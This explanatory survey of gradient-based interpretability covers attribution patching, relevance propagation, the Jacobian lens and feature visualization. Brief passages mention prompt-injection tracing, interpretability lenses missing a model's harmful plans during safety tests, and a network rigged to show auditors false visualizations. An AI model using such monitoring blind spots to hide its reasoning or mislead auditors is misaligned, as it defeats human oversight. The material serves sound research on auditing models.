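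The third test is good evidence that attention weights carry information about which words are useful for the task, but it doesn't show that a particular prediction depended on the highlighted words. The fourth test confirms that a model can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves cautioned anyone looking for the one faithful explanation, so the two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest.

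Both studied networks with one attention layer, while a transformer has several heads in every layer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that people who want to know which inputs matter should use saliency methods rather than attention. In each of three sets of results in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), integrated gradients, a saliency method, located the relevant tokens better than attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers.

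### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Gradient-based scores have limits too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

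The difficulty appears even with a single feature, where completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(b). Let the baseline b be 0 and the input x be 2. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 2. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, yet a small increase in it raises A's output and lowers B's.

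In the general theorem, a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to δ, and may look only at the attribution. For every possible decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right about models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance for models that fit the second. No rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on both.

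The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of ±δ. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few values, which would cover tokens. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient for small enough changes, since the gradient doesn't depend on a baseline.

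This result is a worst case over all models in the class, and the methods could do better on trained networks. But in experiments on tabular data and images, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature mattered at all. On single pixels, the plain gradient did no better. The experiments did not include a language model. The practical advice is to state the question precisely and then query the model many times. For example, to find out whether "noisy but clean" would score lower without "clean", one can delete the word and run the model again.

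*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with the proof checked in Lean. When features carry overlapping information, equally good models can disagree about which one matters, and then no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Words in a sentence often carry overlapping information.

### Answers that depend on thousands of tokens

A classifier gives one score to explain, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and each depends on those before it. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain one 5,000-token response.

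They also found that when a model reasons before answering, most of the attribution goes to its reasoning instead of the input text, a problem that a faster computer would not solve. They had Qwen-3 8B retrieve several facts from a long text and traced its final answer back with AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backward through a transformer. The model's reasoning received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% as the reasoning got longer. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant input tokens ranked in the top tenth. When it reasoned first, fewer than 10% did, which is no better than a random ranking. The scores correctly reflect that the answer depends most directly on the reasoning, but a user can't learn from them which part of the document mattered.

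Pan and colleagues' remedy, FlashTrace, first attributes the answer to the reasoning, then attributes the most important reasoning tokens to the prompt. It takes under 20 seconds for 5,000 tokens, while the fastest rival takes 38 minutes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) also follows influence through the generated text, and reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. Other methods score units larger than a single token. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) scores whole sentences, and finds that the most influential ones tend to be about planning or backtracking. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores units of reasoning without gradients. It runs the model repeatedly, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

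Simple deletion did badly in Pan and colleagues' comparison. On tasks where the model follows a chain of variable assignments, it ranked at most 6% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, while FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% there. This is probably because the test keeps the model's reasoning in place, and the reasoning already repeats the facts, so deleting them from the prompt changes little. The test measures how much the prompt matters once the reasoning is written, but the user wants to know which parts of the prompt the answer came from.

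*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) returned to baselines. It replaces the prompt tokens of interest with the marker that normally ends a text, keeps the response fixed, and divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. On Qwen3-8B it beat six other methods, including FlashTrace, on 10 of 13 tasks in one deletion test and 11 in another. When there were two facts to find, its highest-scoring tenth of tokens contained 67% of the evidence, against 46% for FlashTrace, but with eight facts its share fell to 14%. The deletion tests favour it somewhat, because they mask tokens with the same end marker used to compute its scores. Since the response stays fixed, the scores can't show what the model would have written from a different prompt.

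Integrated gradients is not reliably better than the simpler gradient times input, even for explaining a single next word. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on six language models and two datasets. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the probability of the correct word fell. Integrated gradients, with 20 steps along the path, clearly beat gradient times input in one of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, clearly lost in six and roughly tied in five. Both methods did far better than choosing tokens at random.

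People still use token attribution when they need to find a passage quickly. *TracLLM* (2025) lists debugging, showing users the sources of an answer, and tracing attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document the model reads. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses integrated gradients to pick out the parts of reasoning traces worth training on. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends attribution to models that reason over images and text together, and calibrates the scores because image and text tokens are scored on different scales. False leads matter least when someone is investigating an attack, because they can remove the suspect passage, rerun the model, and see whether the bad behaviour stops.

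## Gradient methods applied to a model's internal activations

Computing a saliency map requires a backward pass from the output to the input, which also produces a gradient for every neuron and attention head in between. Saliency methods discard these internal gradients. Other methods use them to find which parts of a language model matter for a particular behaviour or, since July 2026, to turn a middle layer's activations into words. The calculation is almost the same as for a saliency map, but researchers can check the results by changing an activation and running the rest of the model.

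### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers replace one internal activation with its value from another input and measure how the output changes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda demonstrates the method on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". The metric is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

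The model runs on the corrupted prompt, with one activation pasted in from the clean run. If the metric moves towards "Mary", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. Repeating this for the residual stream at every layer and position shows that the information about who gave the bag stays at the giver's name until layers 7 and 8, and then shifts to the last token. The prompts are so similar because the computations GPT-2 does in both runs, such as recognizing English and working out that a name comes next, then cancel out.

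The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name. Pasting the clean value of either one into the corrupted run fixes the answer, so both look important. Pasting a corrupted value into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the name. If the model needs both heads, pasting in one clean value doesn't fix the answer, but pasting in one corrupted value breaks it.

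Activation patching did not come from vision. Zhang and Nanda (2024) cite a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, who were looking for gender bias in language models, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Patching takes a lot of compute because every patch needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

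### Attribution patching

Gradients offer a shortcut. Let f(a) be the metric as a function of one activation, a₀ its value in the current run and a₁ its value in the other run. Patching measures f(a₁) − f(a₀). A Taylor expansion around a₀ gives

f(a₁) = f(a₀) + (a₁ − a₀) · ∂f/∂a + higher-order terms,

and dropping the higher-order terms leaves

f(a₁) − f(a₀) ≈ (a₁ − a₀) · ∂f/∂a, with the gradient taken at a₀.

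This is attribution patching. Apart from its sign, it is gradient times input with the other run's activation as the baseline instead of zero. This baseline avoids the problem that text classifiers had with baselines, because the model produced a₁ on a real prompt. Two forward passes give a₀ and a₁ for every activation in the model, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimated that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position.

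The approximation is linear, so it is less accurate where the metric curves. For example, a hypothetical attention head might give the token "John" a weight of σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z measures how well the head's query matches that token's key. If the head adds 4σ(z) to the metric, the gradient with respect to z is 4σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

| Patch | Gradient at the start | Estimated change | True change |
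|---|---|---|---|
| z from 0 to 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| z from 6 to 0 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −1.99 |
| z from 0 to 6 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 1.99 |

For the small change, the estimate is nearly perfect. In the second row, the head already gives "John" almost all of its attention, so the curve is flat, as it was for the saturated pixel, and the estimate is more than 30 times too small. The third row has the opposite error, an overestimate, which is easy to catch. Researchers who actually patch the highest-ranked parts will soon find that this head matters less than estimated, but they won't recheck a head with a score of −0.06.

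Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on parts that attribution patching wrongly scores as unimportant, and found two common causes. One is saturated attention, which they fix by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after. In the second row of the table, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.500, and multiplying this change by the remaining gradient of 4 gives the correct value, −1.99. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

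The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. If a neuron raises the metric by 2.00 directly and lowers it by 1.90 through later layers, its true effect is 0.10. But if the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate is 2.00 − 1.995 = 0.005. The fix is to block the gradient through one later layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

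The team tested these methods on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked each model's parts by attribution patching, then ran true patching on the top ones. This found the important parts with less compute than any alternative they tried, such as patching random groups. It worked only somewhat less well when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. The attention repair recovered most of the wrongly dismissed heads in one test on the largest model, while the cancellation repair recovered a few neurons. True patching takes so much compute that they could check only a small set of prompts.

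Attribution patching also helps researchers map circuits. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to the connections between a model's components and found that it outperformed all automated methods available at the time.

Attribution patching is much less reliable for large parts of a model. On GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it agreed well with true patching for the outputs of single heads, but poorly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. The method is a linear approximation, while replacing the entire stream is a big change and each layer applies a nonlinear normalization to the stream before using it. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. Since there are only about 50,000 possible tokens, the points on a straight line between two embeddings may not be meaningful.

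### Relevance propagation returns from image classification

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel, is a better fix for these cases. It treats the output score as relevance and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, LRP divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer. For linear layers, this basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. Variants reduce noise or favour positive contributions.

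In transformers, gradient-times-input scores can fail to add up to the output they are meant to explain. Normalization is one cause. Doubling the whole residual stream leaves the normalized stream unchanged, so the scores summed over the stream come to zero, however much the output depends on it. Another cause is the gate, used in many newer models, which multiplies two numbers. If these are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12.

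*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) collects rules for these operations that affect only the backward pass, so the model's outputs do not change. One rule treats the divisor in the normalization as a constant. Another halves the credit at a gate, so that when the gate multiplies 2 by 3, each number receives 3. A third applies to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies x by a factor Φ(x), and holds that factor constant. AttnLRP, which Pan and colleagues used to trace long answers back to the prompt, belongs to the same family of methods.

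RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with the coefficient from LRP. The team compared both methods with true patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. The table gives the correlation with true patching for four of their eight models, rounded to two decimals, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
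|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The results were weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, although large models are where a shortcut is most needed. All the prompts came from three sentence templates. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method could score 0.95 and still overstate every effect threefold.

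In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in a small Pythia model. The circuits they found with RelP reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path. However, RelP requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture.

### The Jacobian lens

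Attribution patching explains one output on one pair of prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used gradients to find, more generally, which words an activation tends to make a model say.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, takes the residual stream h at a middle layer ℓ and a position t. It computes how a small change there would alter the final layer's stream at the same position and at every later position t′. The result is a Jacobian, a table with one gradient for each pair of an output number and an input number. The team averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each:

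J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores. In effect, J_ℓ replaces all the layers after ℓ, and the output is a ranked list of words. Leaving J_ℓ out gives an older tool called the logit lens.

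Averaging over many texts separates a concept from its use in one text. In a question about legs, a representation of "spider" makes the model more likely to output "8". Few other texts use spiders that way, but in many of them the same representation makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. The method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector.

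The main evidence comes from swapping these vectors. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not contain the word "spider", but "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", then exchanged the two amounts without changing anything else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

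Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17%, as one would expect if the model computes the animal first. If the vector for "spider" simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

Other swaps often failed. The team replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps with months, animals and number words. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved words that had barely registered in the lens before the swap, especially number words.

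In another test, the researchers replaced the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently also represents the language in a form that the lens vectors do not capture.

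Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's representations of concepts into a part made of a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. Part of this gap follows from the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. The questions with an unstated step are a fairer test, because the model never has to output the intermediate word. On those questions, swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%.

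The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which a thought is conscious if the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems. The team sees a functional parallel but takes no position on whether models have experiences. The swap results do not depend on that parallel.

### Replication and limits

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is a public assessment that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, with whom it shared a draft in advance. The reviewer reports building a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with two junior colleagues, using only 25 text samples, and reproducing several of the experiments. The control for depth gave less clear results. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, as one would expect if "France" and "Paris" merely shared a general Frenchness. The reviewer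 still thought there was strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives a rough view of it. The reviewer recommends the J-lens more for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, by a self-described beginner, reports a negative result. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This is consistent with the original paper, which also ranks the J-lens last at predicting the next token and treats that as a sign that it shows something else. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the following few tokens, which is closer to its purpose. The replication did not look for unstated intermediate steps. Its larger model had only 355 million parameters, and Gurnee and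 colleagues say they do not know how well the method works on small models.

They list several other limits. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these are related. Some lists make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the layers most are noise. A well-practised habit might also bypass these directions, so finding no sign of a harmful plan does not prove that a model has none. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token problem.

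Theoretical work has begun to explain which features the averaging favours. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, which are roughly directions in which a small disturbance grows as it travels through the model and has a consistent effect across positions. A feature can matter in one context without being coherent, so the lens is likely to miss some features the model uses. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the average Jacobian to the best linear prediction of the output. The two would coincide if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, and the paper works out how they differ when activations do not.

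*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the J-lens to vision models as well as language models. It reports that the J-lens directions in the two kinds of model approximately agree once one set is rotated to match the other. The agreement extends to video models.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The noise in early layers could mean that nothing there corresponds to words yet, or that something does but the lens cannot read it. The R-lens, released in August 2026, tests the second possibility by computing the Jacobians with the relevance rules from RelP. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a set of released files, contains both lenses for the same models. Each pair uses the same 25 text samples, so that only the gradients differ.

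The developers gave both lenses prompts with a known hidden concept and counted how often the concept appeared among each lens's top ten words. The R-lens did better on every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14. At least some of the noise in the early layers therefore came from the J-lens rather than the model.

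When "Japan" appears in an early layer, it might be only a word association with "sushi". The developers also removed the hidden concept's direction from the model's activations on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the R-lens direction than when they removed the J-lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. Most concepts that the R-lens finds in early layers also appear in the J-lens in later layers, so the R-lens is mainly useful for following a computation from layer to layer.

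In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It deals with noise in the average, since some token positions have very erratic gradients. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also uses the R-lens's relevance rules and filters out spurious words at the end. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds hidden intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, though they ask readers to treat the result like an informal talk at a lab meeting. The filter complicates the comparison, because deleting junk words moves the remaining words up the list even if the underlying directions are no better.

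### Why these methods fared better than saliency maps

Guided backpropagation and RelP both alter the backward pass, but people judged guided backpropagation by its crisp pictures, while researchers tested RelP against measured values. The same test showed that attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured values in GPT-2 Large, a failure that would have been hard to notice in a heat map.

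Deleting a word or blurring part of a photograph also has a measurable effect, but it can produce an unnatural input. Patching instead replaces an activation with one from a similar prompt. Attribution patching aims to predict the effect of that replacement, whereas researchers had not agreed on what saliency maps should predict.

Patching is not a perfect standard either. Zhang and Nanda found many variants in use and little consensus about them, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of pitfalls in choosing the metric. GPT-2 Small also has backup heads that take over when an earlier head fails, so patching the earlier head may have little effect. The linear estimate does not account for this takeover, so it can still flag the earlier head as important and may be more useful than patching in such a case.

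The check on lens readings is weaker. Researchers know which hidden word to expect in a puzzle about spiders, but they have no correct list to compare with when "fake" appears in the lens during a model's safety test. They can remove or swap the word and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But swaps failed in 30% to 46% of trials even on questions with known intermediate steps, so a swap that changes nothing does not show that the reading was wrong.

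## Synthesizing inputs that excite a neuron, in images and in text

Feature visualization uses gradients to search for an image or a text that makes a chosen neuron as active as possible, whereas the gradient methods covered so far analyze how a model processes an input it is given. On image classifiers, it produces striking pictures, and researchers relied on them heavily when they described InceptionV1's neurons. Later tests found that people learn more about a neuron from ordinary photographs. On language models, no search worked well until 2024, and researchers still interpret most neurons by reading the real text that activates them.

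### From noise to a readable picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out a recipe that many later studies of InceptionV1 adopted. The image x starts as random noise. At each step, the method computes the gradient of a channel's activation a(x) with respect to the pixels and moves the image a little way along it:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η is the step size. Most of their pictures took 2,560 steps. The same procedure can target a single position in a channel, a whole layer or an output category. For a category, they got better pictures by raising its raw score than by raising its probability. One possible reason is that the easiest way to make "goose" more probable is often to remove the evidence for everything else.

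Without restrictions, the search produces fine-grained noise that strongly excites the neuron but that people can't interpret. These images seem closely related to adversarial examples, such as the altered panda that VGG-16 classified as a hat. Nobody fully understands where the noise comes from, but pooling and strided convolutions contribute by creating checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Regularizers restrict the search so that it produces images people can interpret.

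Frequency penalties target the noise directly, either by penalizing large differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at each step. Both methods also weaken real edges, because neighbouring pixels differ sharply there too.

For another regularizer, transformation robustness, the recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels before each step, then rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid stops exciting the neuron after these changes, but a curve or an eye still excites it and so builds up over many steps.

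The recipe also has the optimizer adjust the strengths of waves of different widths (the image's Fourier components) instead of single pixels. It scales them so that fine detail grows more slowly than broad shapes, and does something similar for colours, which are strongly correlated in photographs. The pictures look better and develop faster, though Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

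The strongest restriction is a learned prior, a second network trained on photographs that keeps the search among realistic images. This produces the most lifelike results, but it can be unclear which details came from the classifier and which from the second network.

Instead of synthesizing an image, one could pick the photographs that excite the neuron most. The argument for synthesis is that photographs show what excites the neuron alongside things that merely accompany it. For example, dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs may not show which of the two excites the neuron, while a synthetic image could contain an eye alone.

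A synthetic image shows only one extreme case. *Feature Visualization* partly remedies this by generating several images together and penalizing similarity between them. For one neuron, a single image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, but the varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects fur texture. The photographs that most excited the neuron were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the penalty can also add details unrelated to the neuron.

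### What people can predict from the pictures

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict what else will activate that neuron. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Each participant saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it least, either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activates it more.

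People without any references scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. In the first experiment, with ten people, synthetic references raised the score to 82% and photographs raised it to 92%. People also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the scores were 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. With a single reference image, the scores fell to about 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph.

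Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the two images in the question were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network processes natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is to predict a classifier's behaviour on photographs, but it leaves open whether synthetic images are better at isolating what causes the activation, which was the original argument for them.

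Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that argument. If synthetic images show what causes a channel to activate, people who have seen them should know which part of a photograph matters. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

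Synthetic references gave online participants no advantage over photographs in this test. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic references, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the key patch. With no references, they scored 60%, because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scored about 63%. Two of the researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the online participants when they took it. A square of fixed size cannot always cover exactly the part that matters, so a finer test might still find a difference.

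Both studies used InceptionV1, the network on which researchers had mostly tuned the synthesis method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task on nine vision models, with 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. People scored around 80% with photographs on all of them. Photographs beat synthetic images on every model where the team compared the two, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, which gave clearer synthetic images than its ordinary counterpart. The method had trouble moving to a new architecture even within vision, as the team made no synthetic images for vision transformers because there was no generally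 accepted way to do so.

The scores also depended on the test images being easy. On two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but chose test photographs with slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile for the strongly activating ones. Scores fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with photographic ones. People had learned something about what excites a unit most, but little about how it responds to typical images.

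### Pictures unrelated to normal processing

A network can even respond to photographs in one way and produce a synthetic picture of something else entirely. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built such a network out of InceptionV1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The team added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the noisy or synthetic images that arise during feature visualization. With a large constant k, the added circuit amounts to

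B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C.

On a photograph, E is 1, so the large negative term sets B to 0, and the new unit A copies the feather unit. During feature visualization, E is 0, which sets C to 0, so A copies the donut unit and the search produces a picture of a donut. The team repeated this for every unit in the last layer and could shuffle the visualizations among the units or turn them all into the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally misclassified a photograph as a synthesized image or the reverse.

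A second trick needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so an added unit with a high enough threshold stays inactive on photographs but determines the image that the search produces. Applying this trick to ResNet-50 made the synthetic images for all 512 units of one layer nearly identical and left accuracy unchanged.

Few people would tamper with their own network like this, although a company might to mislead an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They made synthetic images for its output categories and recorded which units each image activated throughout the network. If a synthetic "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs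 of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

Low similarity in the earliest layers may not matter much, since a synthetic cat can have odd colours and textures and still have the right ears. Low similarity is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. But the check covers only images optimized for output categories, which involve every layer of the network. A curve detector near the input has few layers before it, so there is much less room for an image to excite it through unusual activity in those layers. The evidence for curve detectors also included many other tests.

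Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for functions in general, knowing the most and least exciting inputs reveals very little about the function. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and someone knows the exact images that produce both values. Always guessing 5 for other images gives an error of at most 5. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any neural network, there is another network with the same two extreme images and values on which the rule's largest error is at least 5. No rule can even be guaranteed to tell whether an activation is nearer to 0 or to 10.

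This is a worst case that trained networks evidently don't reach, since people who saw the synthetic images did better than chance. The argument applies equally to the photographs that excite a neuron most, which also show only the top of its range. It fits the sharp drop in scores when Zimmermann and colleagues used test images with less extreme activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore but not to confirm, and always together with examples from a dataset.

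### Why the search stalled on text

For language models, the first problem was finding an input made of real tokens, because gradient steps in embedding space rarely end on a token's embedding. Suppose embeddings have two entries, x and y, the vocabulary has two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the neuron's activation is ReLU(x + y − 1). Gradient ascent soon reaches (5, 5), where the activation is 9. Replacing this point with either token's embedding reduces the activation to 0.

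Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, ran into this difficulty when they adapted feature visualization to BERT. Thompson and colleagues recount that the tokens nearest to an optimized embedding could produce low activations. Using a weighted mixture of tokens that gradually settles on one did not work on BERT either. Baeumel (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, reported that single neurons did not represent clear-cut units such as words, so part of the problem may be the choice of single neurons as targets.

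The regularizers for images do not help much with text, because one can't blur a sentence or rotate it by five degrees. The natural replacement is a learned prior, since a language model already estimates how likely a piece of text is. Without a prior, the search tends to return gibberish, much as an image search without regularizers returns noise.

### Swapping one token at a time

Thompson and colleagues avoided the rounding problem by keeping every prompt made of real tokens throughout the search. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a token-swapping method from research on adversarial prompts. For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximizes

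L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t),

where f(t) is the activation of the chosen neuron and H(t) is the average surprise of a language model at each next token, known as cross-entropy. Fluent text has a low H. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts.

If one prompt has an activation of 6 and a cross-entropy of 4, and a stranger one has 9 and 8, then λ = 1 gives them 2 and 1 and favours the fluent prompt. With λ = 0.1, they score 5.6 and 8.2, and the strange prompt wins. No single value of λ suits every neuron, so EPO uses eight values at once and returns a range of prompts from fluent to garbled. Each round works as follows:

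1. For each of eight prompts, one backward pass estimates how much every possible token swap at every position would improve L.
2. At each position, the algorithm shortlists the 512 most promising tokens.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped for a shortlisted one, and runs the model on all of them.
4. For each value of λ, it keeps the variant with the best measured score.

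The estimate in the first step is (e_new − e_old) · ∂L/∂e, where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens. Attribution patching uses the same linear approximation, and both methods use it only to choose candidates for a real test. The algorithm discards all but one prompt every 30 rounds because otherwise it often gets stuck. A run of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

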